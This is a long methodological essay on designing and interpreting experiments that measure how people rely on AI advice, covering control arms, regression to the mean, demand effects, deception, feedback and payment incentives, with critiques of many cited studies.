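People ended up sharing the model's mistake 97 times when they answered before seeing any advice, and 73 times when the advice was beside the faces. The gap seems to come mostly from the 31 times that people who answered first gave up a right answer when the model contradicted them. Kokje and colleagues instead attribute it to the other 66 trials, on which the person had already made the same error as the model, so no advice appeared to prompt a second look. But people made the model's mistake about as often, 73 times, with the advice beside the faces. This explanation is tentative because the model was wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs.

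Overall accuracy was 93.2% with advice after a contradiction and about 92.3% with advice beside the faces. The difference was not significant, but both were significantly higher than accuracy without advice.

This experiment cannot isolate the effect of answering first, because it changed two things at once. In one condition, people answered before seeing any advice, and they saw advice only when it contradicted their answer, on 530 of 3,440 trials. Adding a condition in which people answer first and then always see the advice would separate the two effects. Comparing it with the condition that showed advice beside the faces would show the effect of timing, and comparing it with the condition that showed advice only after a contradiction would show the effect of selective display.

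Showing advice on only some decisions can itself affect how often people accept it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions. Everyone answered before seeing any advice. One group was told that the AI system would advise only when its input was likely to help, and the system withheld its advice on two randomly chosen decisions. On the last two decisions, where everyone got advice, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted it 53.3% of the time if the system had been selective and 38.2% if it had always advised. Everyone else accepted advice slightly less often from the selective system (68.1% against 73.4%), but that difference may be due to chance. Because the instructions also differed, the experiment can't separate the effect of withholding advice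 from the effect of the reason given for it.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports a similar finding from a much larger experiment. People who saw advice on a random minority of cases moved 77% of the way towards it on average, compared with 32% for people who saw it on every case. The wording of the advice also differed between these groups, but within the first group, people who happened to see advice less often followed it more. So in the face-matching experiment, answering first may have made people less receptive to the advice while its rarity made them more receptive, and the results show only the combined effect.

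### How the first answer may change the second

Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by the measurement itself. Asking people for an initial answer could cause it by making them feel committed to that answer, making them think harder, or showing them that someone is watching for a change.

*What's the Difference?* lists a firm prior commitment among the conditions that strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) may have seen this happen in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. In their first study, 91 people made ten choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. They then read an assessment of what they cared about, supposedly from an AI model but in fact random, and made the same ten choices again. The assessment had no detectable effect. In the second study, of 322 people, those who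 got an assessment read it before making any of these choices. People told that they cared more about life expectancy chose the patient expected to live longer 56% of the time, against 45% for people who got no assessment, a difference just short of statistical significance. Telling people that they cared more about dependants had no clear effect.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people in the first study had already formed rules for choosing and stuck to them. But the researchers also reworded the assessments and changed the patients between the studies, so the contrast is weak evidence about timing.

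Thinking more about a question would differ from committing to an answer because it would give people their own reasons to weigh against the advice, and they might be right to give the advice less weight. A low rate of switching could therefore come from stubbornness or knowledge. Confidence ratings do little to distinguish the two, because both can make people confident. A better sign is whether answering first makes people more resistant only to wrong advice, which would suggest knowledge, or also to right advice, which would suggest stubbornness.

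The third possibility has the least evidence behind it. Participants who answer the same question before and after seeing advice can easily guess what the experiment is about. Some may then switch to seem open-minded, and others may hold firm to seem consistent. The closest evidence concerns the effect of the advice itself. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), seven of the 158 participants who left comments wrote that the AI advice had made them think harder or look at the case again. One felt watched by the AI system, as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision", and spent more time on the patient. Nobody seems to have measured whether asking for a first answer has the same effect.

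### Contamination of later first answers

Researchers treat the initial answer as what a person would have said without the AI system. This assumption is reasonable on the first trial, but by the fortieth trial the person has seen 39 pieces of advice and may have learned what the system tends to recommend.

Noti and Chen found clear signs that advice on earlier cases affects people's initial answers on later ones. Their 1,096 participants each read short descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, how likely each one was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. One group never saw advice. Another made an initial estimate, always saw an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their own. Both groups had the same information about a defendant when they made their initial estimates, so any consistent difference between those estimates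 had to come from advice on earlier defendants.

People who always saw advice came to make initial estimates much like the algorithm's. Noti and Chen measured the gap between people's estimates and the algorithm's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.92 for people who never saw advice and 0.32 for people who always did. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero. People who never saw advice gave zero in 10.5% of their estimates, and were more accurate than usual when they did, but people who always saw advice almost stopped giving zeros.

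When earlier advice has already changed a participant's first answer, reliance looks smaller than it is. Suppose a participant would have put a defendant's risk at 10% at the start of the session, but says 30% after seeing dozens of the algorithm's estimates. The algorithm then estimates 40%, and the participant stays at 30%. The experiment records no movement towards the advice, although the algorithm has shifted this person's answer by 20 points over the session.

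Some of the imitation may be useful learning. People who always saw advice made initial estimates at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 58.0% of cases, compared with 52.5% for people who never saw it. Even so, later initial answers no longer show what people would do without advice.

The danger that earlier advice will contaminate later initial answers is greatest when every trial uses the same scale and the same kind of case. Learning that New York is south of Rome, for example, teaches a participant little about rocks or canoes. Researchers can check for contamination by comparing initial answers with those of a no-advice arm, early and late in the session. They can avoid it by collecting all the initial answers before giving any advice, and reduce it by giving advice on only some trials. In Noti and Chen's experiment, participants who received advice only when a trained model predicted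 it would help still gave a risk of zero in 11.0% of their initial estimates.

### Testing for reactivity

Researchers can directly test whether asking for an initial answer changes people's final answers by randomising who has to give one. Both groups get the same questions and advice, and everyone gives a final answer, so researchers can compare final answers without relying on switching, which they can observe only in the group that gave an initial answer.

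In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs, checking each X-ray for 33 possible findings. An AI system flagged findings as present. Eleven radiologists saw the flags immediately, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Final diagnoses matched the system on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. These figures are close partly because most findings are absent from any one X-ray. When the system flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second 65%.

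The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI system. The other group shows that the same flags can have more influence when radiologists see them from the start. A researcher who had studied only the group that answered first would have missed this and concluded that the system had almost no influence.

The evidence is limited, however. With only 19 radiologists, a few unusual ones could produce a six-point gap, and the researchers balanced the groups by experience instead of assigning people entirely at random. Fogliato and colleagues summarise earlier results, which are mixed. One study found that people relied less on wrong advice if they had answered first, while another detected no effect of the order.

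Researchers can recruit far more people online, and they need large samples to detect small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 50% to 55%, they need about 1,600 independent answers in each arm, and more if each participant contributes several. They should also analyse the results for right and wrong advice separately, because the effects on accuracy can cancel out. Fogliato and colleagues found that, for the findings radiologists could judge most reliably, seeing the flags immediately was associated with higher accuracy when the system was right (96% against 94%) and lower accuracy when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

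If the final answers differ between the two arms, a third arm can help explain why. Participants in this arm see only the question for as long as people usually take to give an initial answer, then see the advice without having stated an answer. If they respond to the advice like people who stated an answer first, the extra time to think probably caused the difference. If they respond like people who saw the advice immediately, the act of stating an answer is the more likely cause.

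## Control groups and change that occurs without advice

People sometimes change an answer because someone asks them again. They may notice a mistake, remember something useful or guess differently. If a participant answers, sees advice and then answers differently, the advice may not have caused the change. To find out how often people would have changed their answers anyway, researchers can add a no-advice arm, in which participants get the same questions and two chances to answer, but no advice.

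### Subtracting the changes that happen anyway

Suppose each arm has 100 disagreement trials. People switch to the advised answer on 52 of them when they receive advice and on 10 when they don't. Advice therefore accounts for 42 switches. Without the no-advice arm, researchers would have attributed all 52 to advice.

Disagreement can be measured even in the arm without advice, because the software picks advice for every trial by the same rule as in the other arm, but only records it there. If it picked Rome and the participant said New York, the trial is a disagreement trial, and a later change to Rome counts as a switch. When a question has more than two options, a change to a third answer does not count.

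The subtraction is fair because people give their initial answers before they see the advice, so the advice cannot affect which trials are disagreements. That is certain only on the first trial, since earlier advice can alter later initial answers, as Noti and Chen found. Researchers should also do the subtraction separately for right and wrong advice, because people who reconsider an answer may correct more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose that, without advice, people switch to the right answer on 15 trials in 100 and to the wrong one on five. Subtracting the average of 10 in both cases would overstate the effect of right advice by five switches and understate the effect of wrong advice by five.

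Numerical answers have the same problem. Suppose a person has only a rough idea of some quantity, so their guesses scatter around 100. They first guess 80. The software would have advised 120 but shows nothing, and when asked again, the person guesses 100. They have moved 20 of the 40 points towards advice they never saw, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Musso's participants, who did see advice, averaged 0.43.

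These chance movements do not simply cancel out over many people. Someone who first says 140 will also tend to come closer to 100 next time, which again looks like movement towards 120. Only people whose first guess was between 100 and 120 will tend to move away from the advice.

### When the starting point is extreme

The person's change from 80 to 100 is an example of regression to the mean. An unusually high or low measurement is often extreme partly by chance, so the next one tends to be closer to the average. This matters most when researchers select extreme trials, as Jones and colleagues did by picking the questions on which people were least confident.

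Answers also improve without advice when researchers select trials on which people made errors. Suppose 100 people guess at random on a two-option question and 50 get it wrong. If those 50 guess again without advice, about 25 will get it right. Researchers can detect this change by applying the same selection rule to a no-advice arm, where advice can't have caused it.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied whether a chatbot can talk people out of conspiracy theories. They kept only participants who rated their belief in a theory at 50 or more out of 100, with an average of about 81, so regression to the mean could lower later ratings. In the first of their two experiments, belief fell by 10.9 points after the chatbot argued against the theory with evidence. But the chatbot disputed the theory in every arm, so the experiment couldn't show how much of the fall would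 have happened anyway. The second experiment added a control group of 203 people who talked to a chatbot about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Their belief fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 for people whose chatbot argued against the theory. Regression to the mean, and anything else that affected both groups, therefore explains only about a tenth of the larger fall.

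The danger is greater when advice pushes people in the direction they would drift anyway. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. For four of the acts, a chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Both persuasion and chance would therefore move ratings towards the middle. For the other four acts, a chatbot only discussed something unrelated.

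The average rating of those other four acts was 5.40 before the conversation, 5.40 just after it and 5.37 two weeks later. But this average could stay level even if ratings were regressing toward the mean, because falls in high ratings could offset rises in low ones. Teng and colleagues therefore split the control ratings at 5. Neither the high nor the low ratings changed significantly within minutes, which supports their finding that the chatbot had an immediate effect. After two weeks, however, the high control ratings had fallen.

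High ratings in the control group also fell, which weakens Teng and colleagues' claim that the chatbot's effect grew over the two weeks. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up, but some of that fall would have happened without the chatbot. Teng and colleagues argue that the effect lasted because these ratings held roughly steady after the conversation while the high control ratings fell. But if only the control ratings fell, the gap between the two groups narrowed. Comparing the change from first rating to last in each group would show how much of the effect remained.

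Jones and colleagues had no control group without advice, so they used a formula to estimate chance switching from each person's stated confidence. Regression to the mean can distort that estimate too, because they chose the questions by confidence. In their third experiment, people's average confidence on the final question was 95%, which gave an estimate of 2.8%. If the same people would have averaged 85% when asked again, the estimate would be 7.5%. The difference hardly matters for conversations in which the chatbot persuaded 38% or 48% of people. It matters more for participants who saw only a one-line message naming the wrong answer, from an assistant they knew had been wrong every time before. Only 6% of them switched, so chance could explain all of those switches.

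### What each control arm can answer

A no-advice arm with two tries measures how much the advice changes people's answers. Other control arms suit other questions:

| Control arm | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No advice, two tries | How much does advice change answers, beyond the effect of a second look? |
| No advice, one try | How do the answers of people who have the AI system differ from those of people who don't? |
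| The same advice, labelled as human | Does it matter that people think the advice comes from an AI system? |
| Uninformative advice | Does the content of the advice matter, or is it enough that some advice appeared? |

When the outcome is only whether people changed their minds, an experiment needs a control group that answers a second time without any intervention. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports how often people revised their rating of whether an AI-written plan and draft were ready to use. Revisions in either direction counted, so even random wavering would raise the figure. Before rating the work again, some groups did an exercise meant to make them think critically, and one group did no exercise. That group revised its ratings least often, which suggests that the exercises prompted some of the other groups' revisions.

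A control group that answers once is enough when people with advice also answer only once, as in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. If people with advice answer twice and the control group answers once, a difference in accuracy could come from the advice or from the second attempt.

People who answer once without advice also show how often an answer matches the advice by coincidence. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 25% of the plans people submitted after seeing AI advice were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 1% of the plans people submitted without advice. So coincidence explains very few of the close matches.

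To test the effect of a source label, researchers give everyone the same advice and change only the source they name. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, did this in three experiments with about 1,500 participants, who estimated the number of people in a photograph. They told participants that the advice came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average estimate of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, the advice was always the true number, and the algorithm label raised the weight of advice by about 0.11.

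Both groups looked at the photograph twice, so changes that would have happened without advice should largely cancel out when researchers compare the labels. But everyone got advice, so the comparison can't show how much the advice changed people's answers. Likewise, Musso's finding that human and AI advisers had similar influence is compatible with both having a great deal of influence or very little.

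The label also affected the initial guesses people made before seeing the advice for each photograph. Over the whole session, people shown the algorithm label were more confident in these guesses and spent less time on them. On the first photograph, before anyone had seen advice, the groups did not differ significantly.

Labelling advice as coming from AI can make people more likely to revise their answers on one task and less likely on another. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) created advice by making small random adjustments to the average answers of about 50 earlier participants. They told some people that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a human, and told both groups that the source was 80% accurate. People given the AI label revised their answers more often when dating paintings, recognising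 cities or guessing someone's income, but less often when detecting sarcasm. These results matched participants' beliefs about the tasks. About two thirds thought AI would do better than the average person at the first three, and 80% thought the average person would do better at detecting sarcasm. The effect of a label on a single task is weak evidence of how people treat AI advice in general.

Replacing the AI system with a human adviser changes the advice as well as who gives it. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people gave their adviser's assigned answer 83% of the time with the chatbot and 65% of the time with a human. The instructions called both "an advisor", but 94% of the people who had talked to the chatbot correctly guessed that it was an AI system. The chatbot's messages were also about four times as long. This comparison cannot show whether the chatbot did better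 because of its arguments or because people knew what it was.

Uninformative advice is the hardest control to design, because any answer on the screen gives participants information they can use. Researchers can instead show a message that the AI system has processed the question, which keeps the interruption and the mention of AI but gives no answer.

Researchers can also give a control group the recommendation without good reasons for it. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) reports an experiment of roughly this kind, in which people judged health-related statements with advice from AI. Advice with a bad explanation changed their beliefs as much as advice with no explanation. Better explanations had more effect, but the increase was small compared with the effect of getting any AI advice.

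Reasons mattered more in two other experiments. When Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to argue against conspiracy theories without using evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, a conversation persuaded 42% of people, while a one-line message naming the answer persuaded 17%. Participants in both experiments started out confident, so contradicting them without giving reasons may not have been enough to change their minds, whereas people judging unfamiliar health claims may have held weaker initial beliefs.

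### Guesses about what the researchers want

A no-advice control group does not remove demand effects, which occur when participants act on their guesses about what the researchers want. Participants who see no advice have less reason to think the researchers want them to change their answers. If some participants who see advice switch just to please the researchers, subtracting the control group's rate of switching leaves those switches in the estimated effect of the advice.

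Costello and colleagues indirectly tested whether people lower their ratings to please researchers by telling one group in advance that the AI system would try to change their minds. If people do this, stating the aim might enlarge the effect. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group and by 10.9 in the group that got no warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, and the warning may have made some people more obliging and others more stubborn.

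Teng and colleagues used a less direct check. Because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, the researchers concluded that people had not noticed the attempt to influence them. However, a person can notice that a chatbot is designed to persuade them without finding it any more or less convincing.

A stronger test would deliberately vary what participants think the researchers expect. Researchers could tell a random half of participants that they expect people to follow the advice, and tell the other half that they expect people to keep their own answers. If both halves then respond to the advice similarly, participants' vaguer guesses about the study's purpose are unlikely to explain much of its result.

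### Inferring acceptance without initial answers

Some experiments have a no-advice arm but no initial answers, because participants in the other arm see the advice along with the question. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined how often people in such experiments accepted advice they would otherwise have disagreed with. They compared AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI system decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. In six of their ten datasets, they had each person's answers from before and after the advice. In the other four, they inferred acceptance from the no-advice group.

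To infer the acceptance rate for each case, the researchers divided the increase in agreement with the AI system when people had advice by the share of the no-advice group that disagreed with the system. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose the system's answer without advice, and 74 of another 100 choose it with advice. Agreement could have risen by 40 people and rose by 14, so the inferred acceptance rate is 14 out of 40, or 35%.

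Because this method compares one answer per person, chance changes between a first and second answer cannot inflate the result. But it assumes that nobody who would have chosen the system's answer without advice rejects it after seeing the advice. Suppose five of the 60 did so, perhaps because they distrust AI. Then 19 of the other 40 must have accepted the advice to bring the total to 74, so the true acceptance rate is almost 48%, while the calculation still gives 35%.

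The method also needs enough people to judge each case. In one of the four datasets, which was about spotting fake hotel reviews, only five people judged each review without advice. With so few answers, chance can make agreement look higher without advice than with it, which gives a negative acceptance rate. Berger and colleagues set negative rates to zero, which raises the average because it removes underestimates but keeps many of the overestimates. They also entered zero wherever the whole no-advice group agreed with the AI system. Those cases had no disagreement to resolve, but counting them as zero lowers the average. It is unclear which effect is larger.

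Across all ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI system adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. The tie-breakers, who had not seen the system's answer, chose it in 71% of disagreements when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. So people were much less likely to accept the system's answer as advice than someone else was to choose it independently. Part of the gap may come from what the first person knew or misunderstood, since someone with a lasting misconception would make the same error on a second try. People may also favour an answer simply because they think of it as their own.

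### Swapping a person's answer with the advice

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested whether people would favour an answer they wrongly believed was their own. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw each of their answers again, beside one supposedly from another participant, and could revise their own. On one or two questions, the researchers secretly swapped the two answers. Someone who had said 65 for Brazil, for example, would read that they had said 76 and that another participant had said 65.

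If people favour their own answers because they remember good reasons for them, this person should move most of the way back to 65. That would give a weight of advice above 0.5, the value at which a person gives the two numbers equal weight. These were the averages among people who did not report noticing the swap:

| Experiment | Ordinary questions | Swapped questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An arbitrary number appeared as the person's own answer | 0.23 | 0.39 |
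| 2. The person's answer about another country appeared as their own | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3. As in experiment 2, with both numbers lowered by one | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4. People had to answer as quickly as possible | 0.16 | 0.22 |

In every experiment, people gave more weight to the number the screen attributed to them than to the one they had actually chosen. They had never given the attributed number as their answer, so they could not have become committed to it by doing so.

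In the first three experiments, people gave the supposed advice significantly more weight on swapped questions, where it was really their own first answer, than on ordinary ones. Trouche and colleagues suggest that repetition may explain this, since people tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. Alternatively, some people may have ignored both numbers and estimated again, which would bring them back towards their first answer.

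When the researchers described the swap afterwards, between 16% and 32% of participants said they had noticed one, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Most of these participants could not identify the altered question, so some had probably not noticed anything. But people with firm views about life expectancy in Brazil were presumably the most likely to notice, so the results mainly concern answers that people did not hold strongly.

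Trouche and colleagues conclude that people are cautious by default about what others tell them, because other people's interests may differ from their own. They also argue that people were not just inventing reasons for the number they believed was theirs, since those who had to answer quickly still favoured it. The experiment with time pressure had only 37 participants after exclusions, who answered only about a second faster than people under no pressure. A demand effect is also possible, because participants may have wanted to look consistent with what the researchers told them they had said.

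The supposed adviser in these experiments was another person, but the result matters for studies of AI advice that remind people of their initial answers, as Bogert and colleagues did. The reminder may itself make people less likely to change those answers. Researchers who use a reminder should also show it in the no-advice arm. Otherwise, the difference between the arms will combine the effects of the advice and the reminder.

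## What participants are told, paid and shown

Many things on the screen can affect how participants treat advice, including a reminder of their first answer. Before the first question, participants may also have read how accurate the AI system is, what the researchers will pay for and whether they will find out the right answers. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* argues that design decisions can bias participants' judgement enough to change the measured effect of a prediction. If every arm gets the same instructions, pay and feedback, these cannot by themselves make the arms differ, but they can make a difference larger or smaller. They also affect how much people in every arm rely on the advice. Researchers therefore keep them constant and report them in full, or vary them at random to measure their effects.

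### Stated accuracy and real accuracy

In *Deciding fast and slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI system was far more accurate than it was. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, describes the experiment and disputes what Rastogi and colleagues made of it. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, predicted whether a student would pass or fail a class. They had the student's background and past results, along with the prediction of a simple statistical model. They started with 15 practice examples and learned the correct answer after each one. The researchers told them that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that bore this out. In the 36 trials that followed, the model did much worse, partly because the researchers had flipped eight of its predictions:

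| | How often the model was right |
|---|---|
| What the workers heard | 85% |
| The 15 practice examples | About 85% |
| The full set of test data | 66.5% |
| The 36 trials, with eight predictions flipped | 58% |

Rastogi and colleagues explained the workers' reliance on wrong predictions as anchoring, the tendency to start from a figure you have just seen and adjust it too little. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this by having people watch a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. If a model's prediction acts as an anchor, people with more time should move further away from it. The workers had between 10 and 25 seconds for each prediction, and those with 25 seconds disagreed with the flipped predictions more often. In a second experiment,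 people who saw the model's predictions were less accurate on the cases it got wrong than people who worked alone.

Collins objects that the workers had good reason to follow the model. Its prediction came with a claim of 85% accuracy, which the practice examples supported, whereas a number from a wheel carries no information about Africa. A worker who would be right 65% of the time alone, and who cannot tell which of the model's predictions are wrong, should follow a model that is right 85% of the time and ignore one that is right 58% of the time. To do as well as unaided people on the cases the model got wrong, the workers would have had to ignore it completely and lose its help on the rest. In the second experiment, people with the model did much better than unaided people on the cases it got right, and overall accuracy was about the same in every group.

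Collins is right that lower accuracy on the model's errors is not evidence of bias, because any sensible use of an imperfect adviser lowers accuracy when the adviser is wrong. The effect of extra time is harder to dismiss, since every worker had heard the same claim about the model. But Collins judges that this effect barely reached statistical significance, and anchoring isn't needed to explain it. People may defer to a model they think is accurate unless they notice a clear reason not to, and they are more likely to notice one in 25 seconds than in 10.

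Collins also suspects that if the model really had been 85% accurate, the complaint would have been that people followed it too little. As support, Collins cites Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This is a reason not to assume that people's usual mistake is to follow AI too much, though it doesn't establish what would have happened in this experiment.

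Researchers can study the effect of stated accuracy without telling participants anything false. They can give one group advice that is right 60% of the time and another group advice that is right 85% of the time, then tell only a random half of each group the true figure. If both groups also see the same few errors, researchers can compare responses to those errors to see how much the stated figure affects people and how much they learn from the advice itself.

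### Deception and debriefing

Experimental economists forbid this kind of deception. One reason, as Collins explains, is that it damages participants' trust in experimenters, which then becomes another variable to account for. Much of the harm falls on other researchers, because online workers may take part in many studies. A worker who learns at the end of one study that the stated accuracy was false may not believe the next researcher, who is telling the truth. That researcher will see low reliance and be unable to tell whether the worker doubted the AI system or the instructions.

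An experiment can give participants plenty of wrong advice without deceiving them about its source. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students at Osaka University read 30 Japanese news articles written by humans, by GPT-2, an early language model, or by a mix of human and machine. The students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, saw another estimate as advice, and estimated again. Depending on the group, the advice was a genuine answer from GPT-4, another student or, in later sessions, an academic linguist. GPT-4's estimates were off by 28 percentage points on average, so the researchers didn't need to plant errors.

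The students earned money for accuracy and the linguists did not, but Fu and Hanaki did not tell this to the students who received the linguists' advice. Most people would consider this omission less serious than a false claim, although knowing about the difference in pay might have changed how much weight those students gave the advice.

When Jones and colleagues had a chatbot argue for false answers, they warned participants in the consent form that the study required some deception and promised a full explanation afterwards. In the instructions, they told participants to think critically because the adviser "may not always be correct", but did not mention that it would be arguing for an assigned answer. Afterwards, participants learned that the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for particular positions, some of them wrong. They also received a list of every question they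 had answered, with the correct answers. Such debriefing is particularly important when false advice persuades participants, because they may otherwise leave the study more certain of something false than when they started.

A warning about deception could make participants more suspicious than ordinary users. After the first experiment, people whose chatbot had been wrong in all four early conversations rated two explanations for its mistakes on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.7 for honest error and 5.9 for deliberate instructions to mislead. People whose chatbot had been right in all four still rated deliberate instructions 4.2 on average, just above the midpoint. The consent form or the question itself may have given them the idea. Every participant received the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether it reduced reliance. Giving randomly chosen groups different warnings would test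 this.

### Enough information to choose well

Many researchers also tell participants too little for anyone to know what they should do. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers can blame their results on people's poor judgement only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best response from everything the researchers provided. Otherwise, participants may have had different ideas of what they were supposed to do.

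Suppose participants must decide whether to book a flight that an AI system predicts will be delayed. The instructions describe the system as 80% accurate, and it is equally accurate for late and punctual flights. Its warnings are right 80% of the time if half of all flights are late, but only 31% of the time if one flight in ten is late, because most warnings are then false alarms. Participants therefore need to know how common delays are to judge whether to believe a warning. They also need to know how the researchers will score their decisions, since passing up a cheap flight may be better or worse than arriving late.

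The best response also does not always turn out well. Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a weather forecast, takes an umbrella and gets no rain. Whether that was a good decision depends on the forecast and on how bad it would be to get wet, so a researcher who marks it wrong because it didn't rain is using a standard the person could not have met.

Hullman and colleagues applied their test to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. The sample predates the chatbot studies, so it doesn't measure current practice, but many recent experiments would also fail the test. Jones and colleagues did not tell participants how often the chatbot would be right, and Marcoccia and colleagues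 did not mention that the model behind their film advice was weak. Rastogi and colleagues did give an accuracy figure, but believing it would have led a rational worker into error.

Leaving out the AI's accuracy may make an experiment more realistic, since people who ask a chatbot about a rash aren't shown how accurate it is on rashes. It doesn't guarantee realism, because real users also bring goals and past experience that participants may not share. An experiment that omits the figure can still show that advice changed people's answers, or that one way of presenting it led to more errors than another, but it cannot support the claim that people used the advice badly.

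### Learning the right answer

People can work out an adviser's accuracy for themselves if they learn the right answer after each question. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomised whether they did. The chatbot was right in all four of its first conversations with a person or wrong in all four. In the fifth, it argued against the answer that the person had got right with the most confidence. The table shows how often it succeeded:

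| | Chatbot right in the first four | Chatbot wrong in the first four |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| People did not | 38% | 48% |

The chatbot's record made a detectable difference only when participants received feedback. That difference was 46 percentage points, which is very large even for groups of about fifty people.

Everyone persuaded in the fifth conversation gave up a correct answer. Feedback made this less common when the chatbot had a bad record (21%, against 48% without feedback) but more common when it had a good one (67% against 38%). It is reasonable to defer to an adviser that has been right four times out of four, but doing so made these people more likely to accept its first mistake.

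The lower row also complicates one of the paper's main conclusions, that trust in the chatbot starts high and falls with evidence of error instead of growing with evidence of success. This conclusion fits the first two experiments, in which people had been unsure about the final question. A chatbot with a perfect record persuaded 95% of them with feedback and 90% without, so feedback could add little. When people started out confident, feedback showing a good record seems to have persuaded many more of them.

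The feedback also showed participants who received it that their own confidence was unreliable, because the first four questions included two they had got wrong while feeling sure of the answer. This may have made them more willing to give up a confident answer in the fifth conversation. Researchers who want to isolate what people learn about the adviser could show them its record on questions they have not answered.

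Participants noticed some errors without feedback. Across the first two experiments, in the first conversation, before the chatbot had any track record, it persuaded 84% of people when it contradicted a wrong answer and 57% when it contradicted a right one. People who were right presumably had better reasons to keep their answers. The second experiment gave no feedback. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot that had been wrong in the first four conversations as wrong somewhat more often than the one that had been right. Yet the two were almost equally persuasive in the fifth conversation, at 89% and 90%. Participants apparently had some sense that the chatbot was unreliable but did not act on it when they were unsure of the answer.

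The right amount of feedback depends on the situation the experiment is meant to represent. A programmer who runs AI-written code may find out within seconds that it fails, while someone who asks about a historical event may never learn that the answer was wrong. An experiment that gave immediate feedback on every trial would make the second person look much better at judging AI advice than they are.

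### Paying for accuracy

Participants who earn the same whatever they answer have little reason to check advice. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether money helps by randomly offering some people 10 cents for each correct answer about a film and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one. Answering "I don't know" earned nothing and cost nothing. The base payment was only 30 pence, so the 60 cents on offer for six correct answers was a substantial bonus in relative terms. These are the results for people with AI advice, without and with the bonus:

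| | Requests for advice, out of six | Correct answers | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | 5.44 → 4.93 | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% |
| Reminder with every question | 5.27 → 4.53 | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
| Reminder with every question, advice always on screen | – | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% |

The bonus made people ask for less advice and answer more accurately in every experiment that measured these outcomes. Among people without AI, it raised accuracy slightly in one experiment and had no effect in the other two. This suggests that people with AI improved mainly because they copied the AI system less. Cheating is an unlikely explanation, since people who looked up answers for money would have done so without AI too. The reminders may have encouraged people to decline, but Marcoccia and colleagues added them in a separate experiment that also dropped the question about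 confidence, so the reminders may not be the cause.

Even with the bonus, people with AI advice declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Under this payment rule, answering pays off on average if a person is more than 50% sure. People with AI advice and a bonus reported average confidence of 73.5%, so answering looked profitable to them, and their low rate of declining doesn't mean they didn't care about the money. A bonus does little to make people decline unless they doubt their answers. When the advice was always on screen, people with the bonus got 14% of questions right and about 79% wrong, which works out at a loss of 39 cents over the six questions. People without AI would have lost about 4 cents.

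In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) used the threat of losing money to put people under pressure. Workers on Mechanical Turk decided whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, answering before and after they saw a classifier's prediction. One group had fixed pay, while the other was told it would start with a bonus and lose part of it for each mistake. For eight of the reviews, the loss was 80 cents from a bonus of $2, so three mistakes would wipe it out. For the other eight, it was 10 cents from a bonus of $1. In the end, everyone received a flat $5 bonus, regardless of mistakes, to guarantee a fair wage.

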